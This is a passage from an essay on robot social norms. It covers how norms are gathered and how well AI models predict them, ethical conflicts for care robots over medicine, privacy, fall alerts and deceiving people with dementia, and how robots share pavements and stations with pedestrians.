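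The answers go into a "starting norm base", to which designers would add material from interviews, manuals and training courses. The robot then plays a "norm learning game", at first in text and later in virtual reality. Someone might tell it that it is at the front desk and must take Ms Jones her medicine. It proposes a sequence of actions, and the person corrects it if it has mistaken the context, overlooked a norm or given one the wrong strength. For example, it may know to be quiet in a patient's room but have to learn to announce itself when it brings medicine.

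Observation reveals little about prohibitions, but in the game a robot can propose a forbidden action without harming anyone and be told that it is forbidden. However, Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the whole system in 2020. Their two studies asked what people should do in these places, so expectations of robots might differ.

### What AI models know about norms

AI models could supply the first draft much more cheaply. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations into 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. A sample of 555 Americans rated how appropriate these were from 0 to 9, and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked language models to predict the average ratings.

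GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Later in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

The comparison gives the models an advantage because they had to guess the average rating, while each participant gave a personal one. A participant with unusual views about kissing in cinemas therefore counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely estimating a shared standard. This is plausible for belching in church but less so for behaviour people know they disagree about. The models also made similar mistakes, so a designer cannot rely on one to catch another's errors. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church at 2.73, while people rated it at 6.43, perhaps because many of them thought of prayer books.

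A robot also has to work out from its cameras which norms apply. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed from a participant's point of view. In one, a person is stuck in mud. Stepping in to help is cooperative but risky, and keeping away is safe but unhelpful. The correct answer is to go to dry ground and let the person hold on to you. People scored 92.4% on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9% on the full set and 64.7% on 200 questions that the researchers had checked more thoroughly. The best score in an earlier version was 45%. More than 70% of the errors came from poor reasoning about norms, and less than a quarter from misperceiving the scene.

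Much stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what the best systems can do in late 2026. But in July 2026, *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) still reported a large gap between how well models achieved their goals and how well they complied with unstated norms. A component that used cues to detect the relevant norms improved the models' plans. Norms also affect what an instruction means. If a guest asks a robot for "the glass", it should presumably not bring one that somebody else has been drinking from. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues) tests this kind of understanding.

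Rezaei and colleagues designed their questions so that people would largely agree on the answers. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence about the case of Emma's drink.

### Seven troubles with following norms

In *The Seven Troubles with Norm-Compliant Robots* (2023), the philosophers Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert argue that a robot may behave badly even if it has learned exactly what people expect, because people follow many norms that are unfair, out of date or privately unpopular. They want researchers to stop assuming that a norm is good because people follow it, not to give up on norm-compliant robots.

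**Norm biases.** Coggins and Steinert imagine a reception robot in western Europe that politely asks visitors to uncover their faces. The receptionists who helped to write its rules were thinking of scarves and sunglasses, but the robot also asks a Muslim woman to remove her veil. Any method that relies on a sample can go wrong like this, including the lift study with its eight respondents, and so can a language model asked for the American average. The best remedy is to recruit people whom the designers are likely to overlook, and to record who holds each norm, as the S in Malle's formula requires. In a lobby where many communities meet, the robot should drop the request unless security depends on it.

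**Paternalism.** A panel that chooses a robot's norms may impose its own idea of what is good for other people. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* describes Jeeves, a student design that would not deliver alcohol while the mother of the household was out. The rule is sensible for her 14-year-old, but applying it to her father-in-law is paternalistic. The poll about Emma was also paternalistic because it let strangers vote on her drink. Adults should be able to set the norms for conduct that affects only themselves. Addiction can undermine their ability to choose, which gives Emma and her doctor a reason to agree on the settings in advance, but it does not justify putting those settings to a vote.

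**Tyranny of the majority.** Letting the users vote avoids some of this paternalism but can harm a minority. If 19 of the 20 residents in a care home want the robot to call bingo numbers at full volume, which is painful for the twentieth, she loses under any method that averages ratings or picks the favourite option, as the lift robot's training did. Requiring a 90% majority would not help her, and Coggins and Steinert warn that large majorities also protect habits nobody has examined. It would be better to treat a serious objection as a reason to look for another option, such as showing the numbers on a screen. Some matters, such as wheelchair access, should not be put to a vote.

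Through **pluralistic ignorance**, people sometimes keep up a norm that most of them dislike, because each believes the others support it. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found this among American students, many of whom disliked heavy drinking but thought their peers approved of it. On a hospital ward, nurses might never interrupt the consultant's round, even for a patient in pain, although most of them privately think they should. A robot that learned by watching them wouldn't interrupt either, and its behaviour would look like further evidence that everybody supports the norm. Surveys can fail too if people give the answer they think is expected. Coggins and Steinert recommend focus groups, but a nurse may be just as reluctant to speak up there. A private questionnaire that asks nurses what they think and what they believe their colleagues think would better reveal the difference.

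Some norms are **paths of least resistance**, which people keep following out of habit even though they know the norms are bad. Staff who sincerely support equality might still choose a male voice for a robot that gives orders and a female voice for one that comforts patients. Quick surveys are especially likely to pick up such norms. Malle's participants had 60 seconds to type whatever came to mind, which works well for finding familiar norms but poorly for finding those that people would defend. Designers can show respondents their first answers alongside the organisation's stated commitments and ask them to choose again. They could also give every robot the same neutral voice, though some staff may dislike that.

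**Outdated norms.** A greeting robot that offered to shake hands would have been polite in January 2020 but a health risk by April, because of COVID-19. Stored survey answers and AI models trained on old text are likely to lag behind such changes. A robot that updates its norms constantly may instead adopt changes too soon, because it cannot easily tell whether the first few people who ignore a norm are being rude or starting a trend. A reasonable compromise is to give each norm a review date and have the robot propose changes for a person to approve.

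A robot may change the expectations that its designers measured before introducing it. Coggins and Steinert describe a robot with a nurse's bedside manner but few of a nurse's abilities. Patients must remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses must remember not to leave patients alone with it for too long. New norms form around these limits, and people may like them less than the old ones. This problem affects every method of measuring expectations, because answers collected before the robot arrives cannot include its effects. The best remedy is a trial period, with a second round of questions after several months and a real possibility of removing the robot. Coggins and Steinert think robots will almost certainly change some norms for the worse. Their evidence comes mainly from other technologies, such as voice assistants that get people used to giving curt commands, so it is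 still unclear how much damage robots would do.

### Ethicists against everyone else

If popular norms can be this unreliable, a designer might prefer to ask ethicists. *From HHI to HRI*, by Borenstein, Melo Cruz and colleagues, describes a project that surveyed both American adults and ethics experts about when deception is acceptable. In one scenario, an adult playing a board game with a child might lose on purpose or let the child cheat. In another, someone teaches an older adult to sort pills into a container. A later survey of the general public kept both scenarios and added two more, in which someone plays the board game with an adult or teaches a young child to swim. Some questions differed only in whether the person was calm or frustrated.

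*A Robot Ethics Dilemma*, from the same project, presents objections to relying on either lay people or experts. A survey of lay people can confuse common practice with morality. Most drivers break the speed limit, for example, but that does not make it right. The researchers counted philosophy professors who teach ethics as experts, and admit that this is an imperfect test. These professors disagree deeply with one another, and an expert on theories of justice may know nothing about pill containers.

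There is also some evidence that expertise does not protect people from ordinary bias. In "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers at least as much as other people. This is a reason not to assume that an ethicist's verdict on a single case is right. Ethicists may still be better than other people at finding objections, which is the more useful skill here. An ethicist reading the accident scenario would probably ask why nobody had consulted the injured person.

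*A Robot Ethics Dilemma* proposes looking for actions that both groups approve of, starting with narrow situations such as board games. Where there is no consensus and little is at stake, it suggests that the robot may do what at least some people find reasonable. Agreement between the groups is useful, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because professors grew up with the same norms as everyone else and may share their blind spots. The low-stakes rule would let a robot lose at draughts on purpose, but it would not help the robot decide what to do about Emma's drink.

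All these surveys asked about interactions between people, and Borenstein and colleagues say it is largely an open question whether the answers apply to robots. A child who finds out that her grandfather let her win a game may take it as affection, but if she finds out that a robot did the same, she may wonder whether she has ever really beaten it. Her parents probably know how much she would mind, but none of the surveys asked them.

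## Conflicting expectations in care

Suppose the resident who refused her tablets and asked the robot to keep quiet refuses them again for the next two evenings. She expects the robot to do as she asked. Her daughter, who visits on Sundays, expects to hear about it. The nurse wants to know tonight, because the missed doses may affect what else she can safely give. The company that runs the home wants a record to show an inspector. Whoever paid for the robot, perhaps an insurer or a local authority, wants evidence that it benefits residents' health enough to justify its price. Taxpayers may be paying too, since *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) notes that Japan's government subsidises care facilities that buy robots. Each of these expectations is reasonable, but the robot cannot meet them all.

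Professional codes settle part of this conflict. The American Nurses Association's code puts a nurse's commitment to the patient first, so the insurer's wishes cannot override the resident's interests. But the code does not bind the insurer, the daughter or the robot's manufacturer. In a private home, there may also be no nurse nearby. About three quarters of people receiving care in Germany live at home, according to *Robotics for good care*, an opinion from the country's national ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat.

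### What 21 focus groups wanted

Draper and Sorell (2017), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, put such disagreements to 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. They and their partners ran 21 focus groups, some with older people, some with relatives and friends who looked after an older person, and some with paid carers. The groups discussed four invented stories about people living alone with Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm.

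In an earlier paper, Sorell and Draper (2014) proposed six values for such robots: autonomy, safety, privacy, independence, social connectedness, and enablement, which means helping people regain abilities. They argued that autonomy should come first when these values conflict. They did not show the groups this ranking, because they wanted to see whether people would arrive at it themselves. People mostly did, except where someone might be seriously harmed.

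This is weaker support for the ranking than it seems. The researchers wrote the stories to bring out conflicts between these six values, which they admit almost certainly biased the results. They also did not count how many people held each view, because they wanted to explore opinions rather than measure them.

The groups differed most over what should happen when talking failed. Older people looked for a compromise but tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail if nobody could find one. Relatives relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. One participant thought a daughter could pretend to press the wrong button on the robot so that her father would come across an online fishing forum he had refused to join. Paid carers preferred to negotiate and conceded less, partly because they had other clients waiting.

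Participants also had no fixed idea of the robot's role. They expected it to obey when they saw it as a servant, but to refuse what a nurse would refuse when they saw it as an extension of the nurse. At other times they saw it as a companion or just a machine. They derived norms from roles, much as Confucian role ethics recommends, but changed the role to suit the story. A resident who sees the robot as a companion she can confide in and a nurse who sees it as a medical instrument will disagree about the tablets even if they agree about how companions and instruments should behave.

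### Refused medicine

Residents tend to insist that an adult may refuse treatment, while doctors and relatives often care more that the patient gets the treatment she needs. The code of Britain's Nursing and Midwifery Council requires nurses to balance a person's best interests against the right to accept or refuse treatment. NICE, which issues health and care guidance in England, gave care homes more specific advice in 2014, saying that staff should record a refusal and any reason the resident gives. If she keeps refusing, they should also tell the prescriber, provided she agrees to this.

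None of this allows a nurse to force tablets on an adult who is capable of deciding, but it leaves open how hard a robot may push. In one of the focus-group stories, Marie, who is 78, has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves around. She is grateful when the robot reminds her to take her antibiotics but irritated when it tells her to put her leg up. The groups found medicine reminders fairly uncontroversial but objected when the robot persisted. An older participant called constant prompting and recording "very Big Brother-ish". Others worried that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot tried to make her walk to the kitchen by refusing to fetch drinks.

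A robot can nag all day, whereas a human carer eventually gets tired or embarrassed, which gives the patient some protection. Draper and Sorell warn that a robot's repetition may wear a person down instead of persuading her. One paid carer suggested letting the person adjust the schedule a little. This seems better because it takes account of her reasons for refusing, which in Marie's case might simply be that she wants to finish her television programme.

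In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which a nurse medicates a patient by force. They first interviewed thirty residents of nine Finnish residential homes, with an average age of 80. The residents heard a story in which a robot nurse did this, and most reacted with aversion or fear. Many became so preoccupied with the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

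The interviewer asked the residents how they would feel if a human nurse did the same, and they disagreed. Some thought it would be worse, because a human would know what she was doing. Others thought it would be less frightening, because the patient could ask her for an explanation or appeal to her sympathy. Two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did.

The researchers then ran four experiments, with about 1,900 people in the main analyses. Participants read a story set in 2035, in which a doctor had ordered a nurse to make sure that a patient took some medicine, because the patient might otherwise be in danger. The nurse had information suggesting that the medicine was not absolutely necessary. Depending on the version, a human or robot nurse either forced the medicine on the patient or left the patient alone. Each participant read one version and rated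 the nurse's decision from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a public library rated forcing medication on a patient lower than respecting the patient's refusal. They rated forced medication almost a full point lower when the nurse was a robot than when the nurse was human. When the nurse respected the refusal, ratings for robot and human nurses did not differ significantly.

The later experiments tested other explanations:

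- Perhaps people assumed that the robot was incompetent. Among 981 online participants, the robot that used force scored 0.58 points below the human when the story described both as competent, and 0.68 below when it described both as incompetent.
- Perhaps people feared a bad outcome. In an experiment with 267 library visitors, the gap was 0.56 points when the patient was unchanged the next day and 0.70 when the patient died of a sudden illness.
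- Perhaps people disliked a robot taking orders from a human. In an experiment with 500 online participants, the gap remained when the doctor was an AI as well.

Whether the nurse used force affected ratings more than whether the nurse was a human or a robot. In the last experiment, the decision to use force or not accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The extra disapproval of robots that used force accounted for 6%.

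Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of principles such as personal autonomy. Their results support the more modest conclusion that participants approved of robots that left the patient alone. A robot with no means of forcing medicine on anyone would also leave her alone, without having to understand autonomy or disobey a doctor. Disobedience was also easier to approve of because the medicine in the story was not strictly necessary.

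Approving of a decision is also different from trusting whoever makes it. *Ethics 4.0* (2023), another experiment on the same kind of conflict, found that people saw a carer who respected a patient's autonomy as warmer but less competent and less trustworthy than one who put the patient's health first. A care provider that chose its robot's behaviour by measuring trust might therefore get a pushier robot than one that asked people which decision was right.

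The roboticist Dieter Vanderelst and his colleague Jurgen Willems asked about milder kinds of pressure. When they advertised their survey, they said that broad agreement would suggest that a robot could have agreed ethical rules, while widely varying answers would mean that each user might have to adjust the robot. They have since published results from 223 respondents in the United States. The respondents read about Annie, who refuses her medicine and will develop one of eight conditions as a result, from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. For each condition, they marked which of 12 actions the robot might take.

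Respondents agreed that the robot may repeat its request and that it must never restrain Annie. For the four least serious conditions, most also rejected taking away her entertainment or blocking her way out. For about half of the combinations of action and condition, more than 75% of respondents gave the same answer. The researchers find this encouraging, but they were looking for rules that almost everyone accepts. With two possible answers, agreement cannot fall below 50%, and at 75% one person in four still disagrees.

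### Reporting health information against the person's wish

Someone who refuses her tablets in her own room may expect nobody else to hear about it. Nurses and doctors expect to learn whatever they need to treat her safely, and relatives often expect to be told what the nurses know. Under the British nursing code, nurses should explain to people how and why carers share information about them. They should pass on confidential information to other professionals only when patient safety or public protection outweighs confidentiality, not just because the information would be useful.

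People in the focus groups had little objection to health professionals getting data directly from the robot for treatment, but they worried about relatives getting the same data. One older participant thought relatives should hear about safety matters, such as a man falling and being unable to get up, but not about anything "too personal".

Some paid carers liked the idea of using a robot to check up on patients. One in the Netherlands approved of a robot that sent measurements straight to the doctor, because then patients "cannot cheat". Another Dutch carer was uneasy that the robot might record her own work and "turn against me".

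Draper and Sorell reject using the robot as a lie detector. Other patients can tell their doctor that they have taken their tablets when they haven't, and doctors know this and allow for it. Draper and Sorell think a patient should not lose this freedom merely because she needs a robot. They would normally let her veto sharing data with particular people or groups. But they think the robot should raise an alarm if missed medicine seriously threatens her safety, even though this may violate her privacy.

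Vanderelst and Willems's respondents agreed that the robot may record Annie's refusal and tell her doctor, or a trusted person she has chosen, if she risks severe Parkinson's disease, severe depression or acute schizophrenia. They did not agree about less serious conditions. A rule based on severity would therefore have public support for the most serious conditions but not for moderate ones, which many ordinary refusals probably involve.

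A robot could protect privacy better than a person in one respect. Draper and Sorell point out that a human carer who finds a stranger in a client's bed, or overhears a call to a betting shop, cannot help understanding what it means and may gossip about it. A robot has no curiosity and passes no judgement. The argument holds for gossip, but if the robot keeps video, the recordings do not fade as a carer's memory does, and other people can search them. A relative who gets access during a quarrel over a will could look through months of footage. The client's privacy therefore depends mostly on what the robot stores and who can open it.

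Collecting the information can also be a problem, even before anyone shares it. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* gives the example of image sensors that detect falls or bathroom use, which may help keep someone alive but can infringe her dignity. It recommends that the patient guide the system and a clinician monitor it. Letting the client switch off the monitoring for short periods would also help, though Draper and Sorell note that an abusive carer could bully the client into switching it off. Someone has to judge which risk is greater in a particular home.

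A defensible arrangement is for the home to tell the resident beforehand that the nurse can see a record of the tablets she refuses. Her daughter learns only what the resident has agreed to share. If the missed doses become dangerous, the nurse talks to the resident first and then, if necessary, to the doctor.

### Preventing a risky but chosen activity

In another of the focus-group stories, Louis is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but recently he lay on a cold floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law had to take turns staying with him. They discovered that he was using the robot to play poker online and often losing money. They have taken away his walking sticks so he has to use a frame. They also want the robot to block the poker site and alert them whenever he falls. Louis says his money is his own business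 and he does not want them rushing round.

He is appealing to the norm that adults may take their own risks, while his daughters-in-law are appealing to a norm of fairness, that someone who relies on others should not make their work needlessly harder. The law largely supports him where the risk is to himself. In England and Wales, for example, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision does not by itself show that a person is unable to decide. But the Act doesn't oblige his daughters-in-law to nurse him if he gets another infection.

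Most participants in every group felt that the robot should call for help if Louis fell, whatever he wanted. Most supported a delay to give him time to get up, and one paid carer suggested calling once he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. They would let him choose whom to alert and, within limits, how long the robot waited, but not let him choose to have nobody come. They gave him more freedom over gambling, and did not think relatives could restrict how he lived to protect an inheritance. Some would accept a block on the robot's access to poker, since he could still gamble in other ways and no one would expect a nurse to suggest a game.

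Two differences between the cases support this split. A man on the floor may be unable to change his mind and call for help, whereas a man at a poker site can stop at any moment. The first man's relatives will also bear much of the burden, while the poker player's losses are his own as long as he stays out of debt.

Liedo (2024) argues in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* that home robots for competent older adults should never act paternalistically. This appears to rule out a compulsory fall alert, at least if it is meant to protect Louis from himself. A defender of the alert could reply that it is meant to protect his daughters-in-law, but this works only if Louis can satisfy them in another way, such as by paying a professional service to respond to his falls. If they still insisted on the alert after that, they would be overriding his wishes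 for his own good.

Many participants tried to avoid the conflict by supposing that Louis had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived. Draper and Sorell develop this into a procedure in which the provider tells the person what the robot can do, asks which functions would be useful, and explains when the person may refuse to cooperate. There should be a trial with the robot, and perhaps also one without it. If the person later ignores the agreement too often, the provider interviews him about taking the robot away.

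The user's agreement may not be freely given. One older participant assumed that the user had not been told to choose between the robot and a care home. A relative in another group wanted users to sign a statement that they were accepting the robot *instead* of going into a care home. One paid carer would tell Louis that without fall alerts "we can't support you staying at home any more". An agreement made on those terms shows only what Louis will tolerate. It would mean more if he could reject particular functions and still get help at home.

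### Comforting deception of a person with dementia

A woman with dementia might stroke a robot cat and ask a carer whether it has eaten. The carer can say that it is a machine, which may upset her, or say that it has just had its dinner. The British professional code requires nurses to act with honesty and integrity at all times, and Sweden's national council on medical ethics took a strict line in 2014 on being truthful about what a robot can do. But nurses also have a duty to relieve distress, and the carer on shift sees that distress first-hand. Relatives may be glad that she is calm or ashamed that she is feeding a toy.

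In "The March of the Robot Dogs" (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people benefit from robot pets mostly by deluding themselves about what the robots are, and that it is wrong to encourage this. Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues observe in "Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people" (2020) that philosophers have raised such worries far more often than researchers have checked whether the people concerned share them.

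Draper and Sorell's findings are of little help here because Care-O-bot's intended users were cognitively able. Their participants thought that failing mental abilities might be a reason to give a person's choices less weight. We cannot simply give autonomy the same priority when someone does not know that she is choosing a machine.

"Deception" also covers several different acts. A carer who lets the woman stroke the cat without correcting her says nothing false. A carer who makes up a story about the cat's dinner tells a small lie that goes along with what she already believes. A manufacturer that programs the cat to cry when she puts it down uses her confusion to keep her attached. This last act is the hardest to justify because it causes distress instead of relieving it.

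A hidden operator can also mislead people. *What helps, what hinders?* reports on focus groups about a mobile robot in group therapy for people with dementia. Participants raised the problem that those attending might think the robot was acting by itself when a person was controlling it out of sight. This goes beyond mistaking a robot cat for a live one, because those attending may also not realise that somebody is watching and listening. The groups also discussed voluntary participation and respect for people who refuse the robot.

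As with the teddy bear RoboTed, designers can at least keep the robot from claiming affection. If the woman asks a talking robot what it is, it can tell her and then turn to something she enjoys. If the truth keeps upsetting her, a carer who knows her should decide what to say. Her earlier views also matter. If she always hated being humoured, her family has a reason to keep the cat away from her, even if it would calm her down.

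### Whose norms should prevail

Aimee van Wynsberghe, the critic of artificial moral agents, would look for the answer in the specific care practice. In "Designing Robots for Care" (2013), she adapted value-sensitive design, in which engineers identify the values a technology affects and design for those values from the start. In her care-centred version, designers describe the setting, the practice, the people involved and the type of robot, then ask how the values of good care appear in that practice. These values, which she takes from the political theorist Joan Tronto, are attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the person receives the care.

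One of her examples is lifting a patient out of bed. A nurse doing this also looks at the patient, notices any pain and earns the patient's trust. A robot that does the lifting by itself may remove all of this, while an exoskeleton that strengthens the nurse's arms preserves it. The method works well for identifying what a robot would displace, but it is less helpful when the values conflict, as when a carer is attentive to Louis's health and he responds by telling her to leave him alone.

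The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argued in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019) that a care system will often have to regulate its own behaviour morally, even if it would be undesirable for machines to replace human carers. *Machine Ethics in Care* (Misselhorn, 2024) discusses whether such a robot could be a moral avatar of its user, acting on the user's own moral convictions. For example, a robot would keep one user's refusals private but report another's because he wants his doctor to know everything.

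A simple tool of this kind already exists. Oliver Bendel and Marc Heimann presented a "morality menu" that lets people pass on their moral and social ideas to a care robot such as Lio, according to Robophilosophy's *The CARE-MOMO in Florence*. Like Bendel's choice of vacuum cleaners, a menu stops working once the robot's actions affect other people. Louis's convictions give him no authority over his daughters-in-law's time, and an avatar of a bigoted patient should not insult the nurses on his behalf. When a person has dementia, it is also unclear whether the robot should follow her earlier convictions or her current wishes.

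Others would prioritise the professional's duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable steps to protect the people in one's charge. A nurse is trained, works under a code that already balances wishes against welfare, and has to answer for what happens. On this view, the robot is her instrument and should follow her norms. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care Monitoring and Companionship*, come fairly close to this view when they accept that carers may sometimes limit an older person's autonomy in the short term. But a duty of care can become a habit of avoiding blame. A provider that fears lawsuits has a reason to report every refusal and every stumble, whether or not this is good for the resident.

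### The patient who begs for morphine

Malle's post on Robohub begins with a case that is hard for all three positions, in which a cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine and the supervising doctor is not available to approve it. The case is harder than Scheutz's example of a person in pain at home because too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, whereas Scheutz stipulated that the medicine would be harmless.

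Van Wynsberghe's method would focus on what pain relief involves. Someone has to notice the pain, judge from the patient's breathing and alertness whether another dose is safe, and watch how he responds. If the robot cannot do these things competently, it should not decide the dose, and the hospital should have designed the task to keep a nurse involved. This is a convincing criticism of the hospital, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do at three in the morning, when the hospital has already left the decision to it without a nurse.

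A moral avatar can do on a patient's behalf only what he would be entitled to do himself. Patients are not generally entitled to prescribe themselves morphine, so the avatar is not bound to give him the drug because he begs for it. A competent patient needs nobody's permission to refuse treatment, however, so the avatar has much more authority when he refuses treatment than when he demands it. The avatar could still be useful when he asks for the drug. If he said last week that he would accept some danger in return for less pain, the robot should pass this on to whichever doctor it reaches.

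The duty of care is the clearest guide to what the robot should do. The robot should give any extra dose that the doctor has already prescribed for such a night, if it is due and the checks for giving it are satisfactory, but should not exceed the prescription. If it cannot give a dose, it should call the ward nurse, the doctor on call and, if necessary, the emergency service, and tell the patient truthfully what it is doing. Participants in experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues approved of a robot that disobeyed by leaving a patient alone, but this does not justify giving a patient a dangerous drug without authority, which is a very different kind of disobedience.

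Hospitals already have a better arrangement for many patients, the patient-controlled pump. The patient presses a button when he decides he needs relief, and the pump gives him a dose unless he has reached the maximum that a clinician has set as safe. The same arrangement would suit a robot, but it does not help a patient who has reached the maximum and is still in agony. He needs a person who can examine him and has the authority to change the limit. A hospital that cannot get such a person to him quickly should not leave him alone with a robot overnight.

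## Conflicting expectations in public spaces

A care home can ask residents, their families and nurses what they want from a robot before switching it on, but a delivery company cannot ask everyone who will walk past its machines. Most people who encounter a robot on the street are bystanders who have not ordered anything or agreed to its presence, and many have no other route to places they need to reach, such as a bus stop.

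No single body decides what behaviour is acceptable in public spaces. A state may define what counts as a delivery robot, a city may issue permits, and a shopping centre makes rules for its own premises. But pedestrians settle among themselves, mostly without speaking, how closely one may walk behind a stranger.

Lena Fiedler, in *What's appropriate?!*, imagines a robot in a Berlin park full of joggers, dog owners, elderly women and teenagers playing loud music. If it addresses everyone in the same formal German, it imposes its designers' manners on everyone. If it adapts to each person, it may speak German to the elderly women and assume that a person of colour speaks English. Fiedler would prefer designers to start from values such as fairness and respect for people's agency, but admits that the methods for doing so are still largely conceptual. Most robots in a park don't need to speak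 to anyone. They mainly have to get past people, a problem engineers have worked on for much longer.

### Manners as distances, speeds and turns

Roboticists call this work social navigation. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goal while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it gets no worse, or even improves. It lists eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell what the robot is trying to do), politeness, social competency (the robot follows local norms), understanding others, proactivity, and fitting the context.

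They suggest treating the first seven as extra objectives for the software, with the context setting how much each one counts. In a simplified form, the robot would choose the path with the lowest cost

J = travel time + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₇c₇

where each c measures how badly a path does on one principle and each w is that principle's weight. A robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor would give politeness a low weight, while one delivering the post in the same corridor would give it a high one. (Engineers would normally make the avoidance of collisions a fixed limit instead of something the robot can trade for speed.)

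To use such a formula, designers have to turn manners into quantities:

- **Distance.** Francis and colleagues illustrate an "intimate" zone of 0.45 metres around a person and a "personal" zone of 1.2 metres, which a robot should normally stay out of.
- **Speed.** A robot might drive more slowly in a nursery than in an office with the same floor plan.
- **Passing side.** Left and right work equally well, so the robot should find out which one people use locally.
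- **Yielding.** The robot predicts whether its path will cross somebody else's, then stops, goes first or proposes who should go.

These numbers cannot be fixed rules. On a pavement two metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres wide and a walker 50 centimetres wide can leave at most 90 centimetres between them, so a robot that never entered anyone's personal zone could not pass. Francis and colleagues accept that the proper distance shrinks in crowds and narrow corridors, where they suggest that the robot call out politely as it approaches.

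Some manners are hard to express as a distance. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) draws on six hours of video the researchers recorded of two kinds of cleaning robot at a large European airport. The robots were technically proficient but had trouble adjusting to people who were adjusting to them, recognising who was walking with whom, and understanding what a place was for. Two people a metre apart may be strangers or a parent and child, and an empty patch of floor in front of a counter may be where the next customer is about to stand. The study's aim was to find out what robots still cannot do, so the recordings do not show how often such trouble occurs.

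Researchers also describe a "halting problem", first analysed in self-driving cars. A machine stops, and people cannot tell whether it is giving way. They hesitate, then start moving just as the machine does, and everyone stops again. Giving way therefore requires the machine to stop and the other person to understand that it is their turn.

A smooth journey may also be due more to the people around the robot than to the robot itself. According to Brown and colleagues, Franziska Babel and her co-workers watched a large commercial cleaning robot at a railway station and saw passengers notice it and get out of its way. Field studies of delivery robots in Europe, the United States and South Korea repeatedly found bystanders accommodating the robots in this way, and in Tallinn passers-by freed robots stuck in the snow. A log with no collisions and few delays is therefore not enough to tell whether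 the robot behaved considerately or pedestrians accommodated it.

### Crossing the stream at a ticket gate

Suppose a cleaning robot has to cross the stream of people leaving a station's ticket gate, and needs its path clear for six seconds. If people arrive independently at an average rate of λ per second, a robot that always yields has to wait for a gap of T seconds, which takes on average

W = (e^(λT) − 1 − λT) / λ

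A robot that never yields crosses immediately, and about λT people have to stop or swerve.

| People per minute | Average wait if the robot always yields | People who stop or swerve if it never yields |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 seconds | 0.5 |
| 20 | 13 seconds | 2 |
| 60 | 6.6 minutes | 6 |

When the station is quiet, always yielding causes almost no delay. At 60 people a minute, a robot that always yields waits for over six minutes, and it is in the way for that time unless it can wait to one side. If it never yields and crosses 50 times a day when the station is that busy, it disrupts 300 people. The real wait would probably be shorter, because passengers leave trains in bursts with gaps between them, and some people would let the robot through.

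A sensible compromise is for the robot to wait half a minute for a gap, then signal and edge forward until somebody lets it take a turn. Francis and colleagues count this kind of initiative as part of social behaviour. They compare it to a four-way junction where every driver waits for the others until one of them goes or waves somebody through. Two delivery robots in Miami got into much the same position. Camron Bridgford, who worked on a 2021 pilot of such robots in four cities, saw each block the other until one backed out, as she recalls in Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*

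The station could do even better by cleaning that stretch of floor at ten in the evening, but a company that delivers lunch cannot wait for the pavement to empty.

### Who gives way on a narrow pavement

A robot 60 centimetres wide and a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide cannot pass each other on a pavement 1.2 metres wide. The robot can keep the wheelchair user safe by stopping, but she still cannot get past. Even on a 1.5-metre pavement, a stationary robot leaves 90 centimetres free, less than the clear width of about 1.2 metres set out in American accessibility guidelines.

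Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described a worse case in "My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot" (2019). As she crossed a busy road with the lights about to change, a delivery robot was standing on the dropped kerb she needed to get off the road. The robot had stopped, as a cautious robot should, but stopping there put her in danger. The university paused the trial.

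Blind pedestrians complain instead that they cannot see a low, quiet machine coming, and that they cannot learn where it is, as they can with a lamp post, because it moves. David Lepofsky, a blind lawyer who leads a disability rights group in Ontario, campaigned against pavement robots, arguing that they are a tripping hazard for blind people and an obstacle for people with limited mobility. Toronto's council banned the robots from pavements in December 2021.

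These complaints support a rule that the robot gives way by leaving enough room, reversing if it has to, and never waits on a dropped kerb. This is arguably stricter than what pedestrians expect of each other. When two people meet on a single-file path, the one who can step aside more easily usually does, and by that standard a jogger might reasonably be asked to wait ten seconds for a robot already halfway along. But the robot cannot reliably tell who can step aside easily, since a painful hip or poor balance may not show. It is safer for it to give way to everyone and to keep off stretches where it could not do so. Operators would then have to use longer routes and could not serve some addresses.

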